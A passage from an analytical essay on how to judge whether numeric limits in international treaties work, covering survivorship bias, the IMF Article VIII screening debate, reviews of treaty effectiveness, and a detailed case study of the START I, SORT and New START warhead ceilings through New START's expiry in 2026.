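The counts are rough because a negotiation counted as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no plans to meet in the next 12. They also leave out ideas that officials dropped before any public talks. Even so, they suggest how many failed negotiations a list of treaties can omit. If half of all negotiations over numeric limits collapsed, the 100 limits in the example above would have come from 200 attempts, and the 80 that worked would be 40% of them.

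Whether to count the collapsed talks depends on the question being asked. They matter to a government deciding whether to try to negotiate a limit, but less to one judging whether an agreed limit will fail to work as intended, particularly since many talks collapse for reasons unrelated to the terms. Canada's talks with Thailand, for example, ended after a military coup.

Agreements that collapsed can also be missing from the evidence, so even a study that includes every available case can suffer from survivorship bias. Geddes imagines a military innovation so useful in the sixteenth century that neighbours conquered every state without it. A historian who surveyed the states of the eighteenth century would find the innovation in all of them and could not show that it had mattered. Waldner and Smith argue in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that a similar bias distorted research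 on oil and dictatorship. Oil had helped to determine which territories on the Arabian Peninsula became sovereign countries, so data sets of "all countries" contained a skewed sample. When they corrected for this, the apparent effect of oil on the survival of autocracies became negligible.

The same reasoning applies to treaties. Suppose 40 limits have no revision procedure. Governments abandon 20 of them when conditions change, and the other 20 work well because they happen to cover things that hardly change. A researcher who looks only at limits now in force will find 20 that work without a revision procedure, and may conclude that such procedures are unnecessary.

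A list of surviving limits can also include bad ones, like the airline cap, that governments never managed to remove, so studying only the survivors does not always make numeric limits look better than they are.

### Screening and the dispute over IMF Article VIII

States also tend to join agreements they would have obeyed anyway, a pattern called screening. A numeric limit makes this easy because a government can compare the number with its own forecast before it signs. If a country expects to land 12,000 tonnes of herring a year, it can accept a quota of 13,000 and keep a perfect compliance record without changing how much it fishes.

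The most instructive argument about screening concerns a commitment that sets no numeric limit. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, a member can commit to leaving current international payments unrestricted, so that an importer, for instance, can always get foreign currency to pay a supplier. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had made this commitment were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar countries that had not. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) used the same data, on up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997, to examine how much of that difference the commitment had caused.

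The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed. Signatories therefore already differed from other countries before signing, so comparing the two groups can't by itself show what effect signing had.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as economic growth or the use of IMF loans. The difficulty is with the ones they cannot. In simplified form, von Stein's model has two parts:

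tendency to sign = measured factors + *u*

tendency to restrict payments = measured factors + *e*

Here *u* and *e* stand for everything unmeasured, such as a government's belief in open markets. If *u* and *e* are unrelated, an ordinary regression can estimate the treaty's effect correctly. But if governments with a high *u* tend to have a low *e*, the estimate includes restraint that those governments would have shown without the treaty. In the full model, the second equation was estimated separately for signatories and non-signatories. Among signatories, the estimated correlation between *u* and *e* was −0.53.

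After allowing for this, von Stein found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing later. She thought the treaty was still useful because signing took enough political effort to deter governments that did not intend to comply, so investors could use the commitment to tell which governments were serious.

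Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that intends to comply when it signs may later face a crisis in which restrictions are tempting, but imposing them would then break a public promise. The treaty may also cause some of the improvement before signing, if governments are preparing to comply.

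They also found a statistical fault in von Stein's model. One variable equalled 1 only in the years after a country had signed, so it predicted signing perfectly, and this kind of model cannot produce reliable estimates from such a variable. Then they checked how much the correction for hidden causes changed the result. For countries that had restricted payments within the past year, their rerun of her model gave an effect of 9.8 points with the correction and 13.7 without it. Hidden causes thus explained about 4 points, and most of the remaining gap with the result from 2000 came from other modelling choices, especially how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

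For their own estimate, they tried to match 66 countries that had signed with others that had the same recent record of restrictions and a similar estimated likelihood of signing. They included membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital as signs of political will, and found matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by an estimated 17.7 percentage points in the year of signature, though the margin of error just included zero. The estimated reduction in the following year was 24.2 points, with a margin of error from 3.9 to 43.1.

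Matching cannot balance factors that nobody measured, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) give an idea of how serious this problem can be in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*. They took 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of matters such as torture and literacy, and added membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor to each. Membership should have had nothing to do with most of these outcomes, but it had a statistically significant "effect" in 34% of the models, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Matching reduced this only to 31%. When they used a treaty on trade in endangered species instead, the figures were 27% before matching and 22% after.

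Article VIII probably restrained some governments, since both sides found an effect soon after a country lifted its restrictions. The size of that effect is much less certain, and the estimate of 24 points could easily be too high. The lesson for numeric limits is that comparing members with non-members does not separate a limit's effect from countries' reasons for joining, even after the usual statistical adjustments.

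### Shallow commitments and the managerial reply

Governments choose what a treaty demands as well as whether to join it. Downs and colleagues argue that compliance is high because most treaties are shallow. In their simple model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from secretly breaking the deal grows faster than the gain from keeping it. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5%, but even the threat of endless retaliation can protect a cut of only about 37%. Governments that dislike punishing each other will therefore tend to agree on small cuts, which they will mostly keep.

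The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but Downs and colleagues also point to real limits. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at about the number that already existed or were under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty was much more ambitious and had far more trouble with cheating. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for instance, was 20% larger than announced. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as the rules became more demanding. The old trade system authorized sanctions only once, while under the WTO a country that wins a dispute can retaliate unless every member agrees to stop it.

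The managerial school stated its position three years before this charge was made, but parts of it still serve as an answer. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) accept that treaties suit the states that sign them, since no state has to sign. They add that negotiating can change what a state wants. Before the talks on protecting the ozone layer, for example, more than half a dozen departments and agencies had to clear the American position, each with its own view of the national interest. Once a treaty exists, officials follow it as a matter of routine, because they have neither the time nor the staff to reconsider every month whether it is worth following. When a state breaks a rule, the reason is often an ambiguous text or a lack of money and expertise, and punishment doesn't fix these problems.

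If that is right, measuring a treaty's depth against the trend before signing can understate it. When two years of negotiation lead a government to start cutting early, the cut becomes part of the trend, and the treaty looks shallow because its effect began before signing. Simmons and Hopkins made much the same point about the years before a country accepted Article VIII.

The managerial position also has a weakness. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that the general tendency to comply is a useful assumption that they think nobody could verify. They ask how one should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. That is a fair reason to distrust any overall compliance rate, but it also means that the good record cannot count as evidence for their view.

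The argument about depth seems the stronger of the two for interpreting a record of compliance. A count of obeyed limits is not very informative unless somebody also estimates how much each limit demanded. Most numeric limits may still achieve something, because a small required cut can be a real one. In an extreme case, the United States had signed 54 "framework agreements" besides its investment and trade treaties. These are mostly three to five pages long and declare an interest in closer economic ties. Konken and Lee could not find a single failed negotiation for one, presumably because the agreements contained so little to oppose.

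Focusing on famous cases can exaggerate the share of limits that misfire, while screening and shallow limits make compliance look more impressive than it is. Correcting one of these biases leaves the others in place, and nobody knows their relative size, so we cannot assume they cancel out.

### What chosen failures can still show

Geddes still thinks cases chosen for their outcome are ideal for working out in detail how something happens and for finding possible causes that nobody had considered.

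The five failures are useful because a single case can establish that a limit can fail in a particular way. The blue whale unit showed that a quota covering several species can leave the rarest one unprotected. A negotiator can check a draft for that fault without knowing how often it ruins limits. A single case can also disprove a general claim. The computer thresholds count against the claim that frequent revision always keeps a limit useful, because governments revised them repeatedly while buyers linked small machines into clusters.

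We cannot tell from these five failures how often limits fail, because the people who cite them did not count the limits that held. We also cannot tell which features cause failure. All five limits were numbers written into an international text, but so was every limit that worked. To learn whether a fixed unit or a slow revision procedure makes failure more likely, we would have to compare limits that have the feature with limits that lack it, using cases chosen without regard to their outcome.

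## How often treaties work in broader samples

Several research projects have studied larger samples of treaties without starting from famous failures. Their findings range from bleak to mildly encouraging, mainly because the researchers measured different things.

### A review of 53 treaties

The most negative finding comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. They combined studies with the methods medical researchers use to pool the results of many trials. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues had published the plan in 2016, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. Studies qualified if they used statistics to measure how an international law affected health or the social conditions behind it. The researchers defined those conditions broadly enough to include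 armed conflict, trade and carbon emissions.

Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that the team went through about 24,000 records and found 224 suitable studies. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the main trade agreement, the GATT, was associated with less.

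The review mostly provides evidence on the counterfactual test, because the studies it pooled tried to estimate what a treaty had changed. It also bears on whether treaties achieved their purpose, since the studies measured outcomes the treaties were meant to improve, such as child labour. It did not test whether states obeyed particular clauses or whether treaties lasted as long as planned.

The title overstates the evidence. A pooled result statistically indistinguishable from zero may mean that the treaties did nothing, or that the studies were too few and too noisy to detect an effect. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge this when they write that many of these treaties either failed or "have been insufficiently studied". The environmental result rests on five treaties. The whole sample is 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and it contains the ones that somebody had the data and the motive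 to evaluate. The review did not pick treaties because they had failed, but its sample is probably still skewed toward well-known ones, since those tend to be the ones evaluated.

Another difficulty is that the pooled average partly reflects how precise the studies were. The original plan was to divide each treaty's effect by the normal spread of the outcome, which gives a rough measure of size. The final review instead used Z-statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose two treaties each cut child labour by 2 percentage points, but the standard error is 2 points in one study and half a point in the other. The Z-statistics are then 1 and 4, although the treaties had the same effect.

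Poirier and Hoffman's main advice is that new treaties outside trade and finance need enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had such mechanisms, compared with two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The advice calls for caution because the case for enforcement outside trade and finance depends on those two environmental treaties, which may have had other things in common. Within trade and finance, treaties worked with or without enforcement.

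The reviewers also found larger effects in studies that measured them from around a treaty's signing than in studies that measured them from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that negotiating changes how governments behave, much as Chayes and Chayes argued. Screening could produce the same pattern if governments sign when they are about to improve anyway.

The treaties that Down To Earth lists as less successful include at least two with numeric limits, the Kyoto Protocol and the 1988 Sofia Protocol. Under the Sofia Protocol, countries agreed to bring their nitrogen oxide emissions back to the 1987 level by the end of 1994. Estimates of its effect depend heavily on the method of comparison. Early estimates found that it had reduced emissions only slightly, but ten years on, the countries that ratified it emitted 18% less than a synthetic control group, a weighted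 mix of other countries used to estimate what the ratifiers would have emitted without the protocol. Earlier research also found that the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions, had no effect, while the synthetic control method gives a reduction of 22%. Neither figure is certain, because a synthetic group can miss hidden differences just as matching can, but they make it hard to count the Sofia and Helsinki limits as failures.

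### A random sample of agreements

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew treaties at random, which critics and defenders of numeric limits have not done. UN members have to register their international agreements, and the UN publishes them in its Treaty Series. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2009) describes listing every agreement filed under certain headings in economics, the environment, human rights and security, then shuffling the lists with a random number generator. She checked the shuffled agreements against five rules, which excluded, for example, those too vague to create clear obligations. Most of the rejected agreements were between one state and an international organization.

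At least two trained people independently coded each treaty text by answering more than 500 questions about it. On average they disagreed on about 4% of the answers, and they settled the differences with Koremenos. Different people judged what problem the states were trying to solve, so that knowing a treaty's design could not bias their judgment.

The finished sample has 234 agreements. The typical one has an expiry date, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones (Koremenos, 2016, *(Re)discovering the continent*). Koremenos found escape clauses, which let a state suspend its obligations in special circumstances, in 19% of agreements and withdrawal clauses in 70% (2016, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*). Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no expiry date, escape clause or withdrawal clause. Koremenos sees such clauses, along with renegotiation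 clauses, as ways for states to cooperate despite an uncertain future.

These figures are evidence against the idea that treaties usually bind states to a text forever. They are weaker evidence that numeric limits can be corrected, because a state's right to leave a treaty is different from a way to change its numbers. The airline convention, the whaling convention, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol all let a state withdraw, so all four would count as flexible. The airline convention's withdrawal clause allowed the United States to threaten to leave, but it did not update the 125,000-franc limit for the states that stayed.

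The project records what treaties say and measures none of the four tests of holding. A researcher could use its expiry dates to test lifespan, but would still have to find out which agreements reached them. The four subject areas also leave out agreements filed only under shipping or aviation, where numeric limits are common.

The UN's list omits talks that collapsed and deals that nobody wrote down or registered. In *Selection issues in international cooperation data sets* (2016), Koremenos argues that whether these omissions matter depends on the population a researcher wants to describe. Registered agreements may be exactly the right population for studying how states design the agreements they conclude. To draw conclusions about a wider group, the researcher has to show that registered agreements are as good as a random sample of that group for the relationship under study.

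### Scores for environmental regimes

Scholars of environmental politics have tried to rate *regimes*, meaning treaties together with the rules and institutions around them. *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (Miles, Underdal and colleagues, 2002) compared fourteen. It classed four as effective: those covering dumping in the North Sea, disposal of low-level radioactive waste at sea, Pacific tuna and the ozone layer. The other ten, including the whaling commission, had mixed or poor results.

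Four out of fourteen is 29%, but that percentage doesn't show how often treaties succeed in general. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, points out that Miles and colleagues deliberately chose cases that differed in how hard the problem was and how power was distributed. A different mix of easy and hard problems would have given a different percentage.

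*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compared that project's findings with those of the International Regimes Database and concluded that regimes clearly make a difference. The handbook chapter *Effectiveness* likewise concludes that most of the regimes scholars have studied had some effect. Having some effect is a weak standard, so this conclusion need not contradict the 2022 review. A regime can meet that standard and still leave most of the problem in place, and a small effect can easily be missed in a statistical average over five treaties.

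A good score also depends on what one compares the result with. Helm and Sprinz, who found no unified approach to this in the literature, proposed a formula that uses two reference points:

score = (result without the regime − actual result) / (result without the regime − best achievable result).

A regime that changed nothing scores 0, and one that achieved the best possible result scores 1. Take the three herring states that land 45,000 tonnes a year but would have landed 60,000 without their treaty. If 40,000 is the best achievable catch, they score

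(60,000 − 45,000) / (60,000 − 40,000) = 0.75,

although they break their own limit every year. The numerator is a counterfactual test, and the denominator brings in the purpose. Compliance does not enter the formula at all, and neither does the number in the treaty.

Mitchell's larger objection is to using such scores to learn which kinds of treaty work best. A few factories made the chemicals that destroy ozone, while millions of people could trade in endangered species. This difference made the ozone treaty easier to enforce and also influenced which enforcement rules governments chose. Anyone who compares the two treaties may therefore credit the rules with a success that was due to the small number of factories. Mitchell recommends comparing treaties that deal with similar problems, such as treaties on high-seas tuna fisheries. The same approach would be sensible for numeric limits.

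### Why a treaty's result does not settle whether its number was right

None of these projects takes the individual numeric limit as its unit. They rate treaties or regimes, and it is tempting to pass the rating on to the numbers inside. The herring treaty shows why that goes wrong:

| Sustainable catch (tonnes) | Limit | Catch landed | States complied | Stock protected | Number was sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
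| 40,000 | 40,000 | 55,000 | No | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 40,000 | 50,000 | 35,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

A herring stock can shrink because states cheated on a sound limit or because they obeyed a limit set at twice the sustainable catch. A study that recorded only the state of the stock would treat these as the same failure. If the limit is too high but a drop in the price of herring keeps boats in port, the treaty looks like a success by both compliance and outcome.

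To judge a treaty's numeric limit, we need to know whether the parties obeyed it, what happened, and what the limit should have been by an estimate independent of the treaty. A single verdict on a whole treaty can also combine limits that vary widely in quality. Under Kyoto, Russia's allowance was far too generous, while other countries had reasonable ones.

### A study that would supply the missing rate

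The share of numeric limits that misfire, called *p* in the formula for famous cases, is therefore still unknown. Finding it would take a lot of work but no new methods.

The study would begin with a list of treaties that someone compiled for another purpose. *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* comes with a public database of 2,280 environmental treaties, concluded between the eighteenth century and 2017, and the UN Treaty Series could supply those on arms, shipping and aviation. The researchers would take treaties that entered into force between, say, 1960 and 2000, including those that have since lapsed. They would search the texts and annexes for every number that sets a cap, a schedule or a trigger, ignoring procedural ones such as the number of ratifications required. An annex can list hundreds of chemicals with a limit for each, so it would be better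 to draw treaties at random first and then one clause from each. Weights could later correct for the smaller chance of selecting each clause in a long annex.

One team would code the features of each limit from the treaty text alone, including its unit, baseline, expiry and revision procedure. Another team would apply the four tests and decide whether the limit had misfired, using sources such as catch records and inspection reports with the treaty's name removed. This borrows Koremenos's separation of coders. Removing the name would not always hide the treaty, because many people would recognize a limit of 1,550 warheads. Coders could note which limits they recognized, and the researchers could then check whether the coders had judged those limits more harshly.

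Every limit would get the same follow-up period, perhaps twenty years from its entry into force, or until its written expiry if that came sooner. Without a fixed period, old limits would have had more time to fail than new ones. A limit that governments abandoned early would stay in the sample.

With 200 limits and a misfire rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points either way, which is small enough to establish whether most limits misfire. Finding out which features matter would take a larger sample. If limits without a quick revision procedure misfired 25% of the time and limits with one 15%, the study would need about 250 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

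Some limits, like the Russian mackerel quota, would be impossible to classify. Reporting a range would show this uncertainty. If the coders found 34 misfires among 200 limits and could not decide on another 30, the misfire rate would be between 17% and 32%, before allowing for sampling error.

The researchers could also use the same sample to measure how misleading the famous cases are, by counting how often books and newspapers mention each limit and comparing the counts for misfires and successes. That would give an estimate of *f*/*s* in the same formula.

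## Warhead and launcher ceilings from START I to the end of New START

Until somebody draws such a sample, the nearest substitute is a series of limits on the same problem. Between 1991 and 2010, Washington and Moscow agreed on three successive ceilings for their long-range nuclear weapons. The numbers and counting rules changed but the kinds of weapon hardly did, so the effect of a counting rule is easier to see here than in a mixed collection of treaties.

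### The three ceilings

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in 1991. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 *delivery vehicles*, meaning land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union broke up a few months later, before the treaty had taken effect, but the limit survived because Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took over the Soviet obligations.

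The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 (SORT) was much looser. It set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads, had no agreed counting rule and placed no limit on launchers. The range applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. New START replaced SORT in February 2011, so neither side had to meet that deadline.

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It set three limits, and each side had until 5 February 2018 to meet them.

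| Treaty | In force | Warheads per side | Delivery vehicles per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000, by an assigned number for each type | 1,600 |
| SORT | 2003–2011 | 1,700–2,200, with no agreed counting rule | No limit |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed | 700 deployed, and 800 launchers in total |

New START's limit of 800 covered bombers and missile launchers, whether or not they were deployed. Without that limit, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos and refilled them as soon as it left the treaty.

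The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads 74% below START I's 6,000. The actual reduction was smaller because the two treaties counted warheads differently.

### How the treaties counted warheads

START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. The American Trident II submarine missile, for example, counted as eight. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite and multiply by the assigned numbers to get a total. That total was a maximum, and the missiles might be carrying far fewer warheads.

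New START counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile. Suppose a country has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 220 submarine missiles with an average of 4.5, and 50 bombers, each of which counts as one warhead. Its total is

(400 × 1) + (220 × 4.5) + (50 × 1) = 1,440 warheads

on 400 + 220 + 50 = 670 delivery vehicles. It is within both limits, with room for another 110 warheads and 30 vehicles. Under START I's method, the submarine missiles alone would have counted as 1,760 if they were Trident IIs.

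The example resembles the American force. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each, and its submarine missiles carry four or five on average. About half the land-based missiles could carry three, and the submarine missiles could carry eight. The country in the example could therefore have far more weapons on its delivery vehicles than the treaty counted:

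| | Number | Warheads counted | Most they could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Submarine missiles | 220 | 990 | 1,760 |
| Bombers | 50 | 50 | 800–1,000 |
| Total | 670 | 1,440 | 3,360–3,560 |

The gap is largest for bombers. Each can carry 16 to 20 weapons, but the negotiators agreed to count it as one, a number the Arms Control Association calls arbitrary. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would find nothing to count. Bombers also take hours to reach their targets, which makes them less suited to a surprise attack than missiles, so a generous rule was easier to accept.

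Both methods had a drawback. START I gave no credit for simply taking a warhead off a missile, because the missile still counted at its assigned number. A country could lower that number for some types, but only through a formal procedure. New START gave full credit at once, so a country could comply by moving warheads into storage. That made compliance easy to achieve and easy to reverse. Russia also complied partly in this way. Analysts think several of its missile types carry fewer warheads than they could.

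The limit of 1,550 also left out warheads in storage and those for shorter-range weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia had about 4,400 warheads for its forces in March 2026. Of these, about 810 were long-range warheads in storage and 1,794 were for shorter-range weapons, so the limit did not cover almost 60% of the stockpile.

### How inspectors checked the count

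START I let inspectors look at the front end of a missile, but only to confirm that it carried no more than its assigned number of warheads. New START required an exact count. Each side gave the other a list of how many warheads were on each missile. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could arrive at short notice at a base with deployed weapons, pick one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover the cones to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Inspectors could also make up to eight visits a year to sites that held only non-deployed equipment.

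The negotiators settled very small details in advance. Inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to *Nukes Without Limits?*, a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it could reveal widespread cheating. If a share *q* of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors checked *n* missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

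1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If one missile in ten was overloaded, ten inspections in one year would have a 65% chance of finding one, and thirty over three years would have a 96% chance. If only one in fifty was overloaded, the chance in one year would be 18%. These figures are somewhat high, because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases. A government could reasonably hope to hide a few dozen extra warheads for a while, but not several hundred.

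Other rules made the lists harder to falsify. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A joint Bilateral Consultative Commission met to settle disputes about what the rules meant.

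### The compliance record

Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*). Russia had little to do, because in the first data exchange, in February 2011, it declared 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed vehicles and was already within the limits on each when the treaty took effect. The United States declared 1,800 warheads on 882 vehicles and had to remove 250 warheads and 182 vehicles.

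The evidence weakened from 2020, when the two sides agreed to pause inspections because of Covid-19. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022. Russia refused, complaining about its own access to American sites, and called off a meeting of the commission that November, according to the Arms Control Association. The two sides were still exchanging data in 2022. In the last full exchange, dated 1 September, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 vehicles, one warhead below the limit.

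In January 2023, the State Department told Congress that it could no longer certify Russia's compliance with the treaty. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department still thought Russia had probably been under the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant.

President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the limits. His conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that France and Britain join arms control talks. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), and responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

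The most serious finding about the number itself is that the State Department (2025) could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads in 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty limits, but thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

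Russia could have slightly exceeded the limit without deciding to cheat. With 1,549 warheads deployed, it was one below the limit. If it had returned a missile with four warheads to duty a week before withdrawing another, it would have had 1,553 deployed for that week. The American assessment relied on satellites and other intelligence, and even the full inspection system would probably have missed such a brief excess.

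Independent estimates also cannot settle whether Russia remains below the old limits. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that in March 2026 Russia had about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarine missiles. The total of 1,596 is 46 over the old limit of 1,550, before counting any bombers. Yet they also write that Russia appears to remain below the limits. The two claims are compatible only because the estimate could easily be wrong by 3%, and they warn that such estimates will become less reliable without treaty data.

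The compliance record is strong until 2020 and fairly good until September 2022. Since then it has depended on American intelligence and Russian promises. Russia clearly broke the rules on inspections and data, but if it exceeded the warhead limit, it probably did so only slightly.

### Expiry and the disputed understanding

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and Presidents Biden and Putin used it in 2021, two days before the original term ran out. Keeping the limits past February 2026 would have required a new treaty or an informal promise.

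Putin offered a promise of that kind on 22 September 2025. Russia would keep to the central limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but without verification. NIPP (2026), an American think tank that opposed an extension, quotes him as warning that American preparations for missile defence interceptors in space could undo the arrangement.

President Trump first said the offer sounded like a good idea. In January 2026, he told the New York Times that if the treaty expired, it expired, and promised a better agreement, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. The United States had not formally replied to the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February.

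That same day, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* described talks in Abu Dhabi between Russian officials and Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner. One source told Axios both sides would observe the treaty's terms for at least six months while they negotiated a new one. Two sources cautioned that both presidents still had to approve the plan. Trump then posted that the treaty was badly negotiated, that Russia was grossly violating it, and that experts should work on a new one instead. The White House press secretary was not aware of any interim agreement.

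Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the next day that there was an "understanding", but he mentioned only that both sides would act responsibly and saw a need to begin talks soon, not that they would keep to 1,550 for six months. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that on 17 February Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said "I know of no such agreement".

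These accounts would be consistent if the envoys had worked out a draft that Trump never approved, though nobody has confirmed this. Yeaw also said the United States had rejected the Russian offer. That left only a conditional promise from Russia. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would hold its forces steady as long as the United States did. American officials said only that they would expand their forces if the president ordered it.

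### Whether either side has loaded more warheads

No public evidence up to December 2026 shows that either country has put more warheads on its missiles since the treaty expired.

In March, only weeks after the treaty expired, Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia had about 1,796 deployed long-range warheads, including some 200 weapons at bomber bases that the treaty would not have counted. The equivalent estimate in 2025 was 1,718, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Both figures are estimates based on indirect evidence, so the difference of 78 does not show that Russia loaded 78 more warheads. Kristensen and colleagues consider their figures fairly close to what Russia declared in 2022, after allowing for the different way of counting bombers.

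The United States has prepared to load more warheads but has not announced that it is loading them. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that the United States was considering a larger deployed force within days of New START's expiry. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the Air Force was ready to put several warheads on its land-based missiles if directed. Congress had also provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes after 1 March 2026. The Navy had closed four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all, to comply with the treaty. The country in the worked example could fill only 30 of those tubes without exceeding the old limit of 700 vehicles.

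How quickly either country could deploy more warheads depends on the weapon. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding a realistic 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, because each boat has to return to port. Land-based missiles would take longest. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, but Kristensen and colleagues think that adding warheads to every land-based missile could take several years. Ten months without a visible build-up is therefore weak evidence that neither side wants one.

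A build-up has also become harder to see. The State Department's annual reports on the treaty ended when the treaty did, so Congress and the public lost what NTI describes as a routine source of information about Russia's arsenal. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations, told CFR that intelligence estimates would widen without inspections and that commanders would then "probably ask for more stuff", which could lead to more warheads.

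### Diplomacy after the treaty

Since February, the United States has held that the next agreement must include China and cover every kind of Russian nuclear weapon. In April, Yeaw told a conference in New York that the United States had given Russia, China and other nuclear powers detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that diplomatic sources could not confirm receiving anything in writing. Trump raised "denuclearization" with President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and said the response was very positive, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement about the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

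In early August, when the six months Axios had described would have ended, the United States and Russia were not holding talks on the subject, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September, Peskov said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" because they would be slow and technical, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

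Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint statement. The last of its four short points repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement sets no numeric limit and does not mention New START or reductions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms control talks. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

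Dialogue has been promised before. The three countries have discussed nuclear matters with France and Britain since 2010 without concrete results on disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In early December, there were still no negotiations on limits in any format.

### Did the limit only match existing plans?

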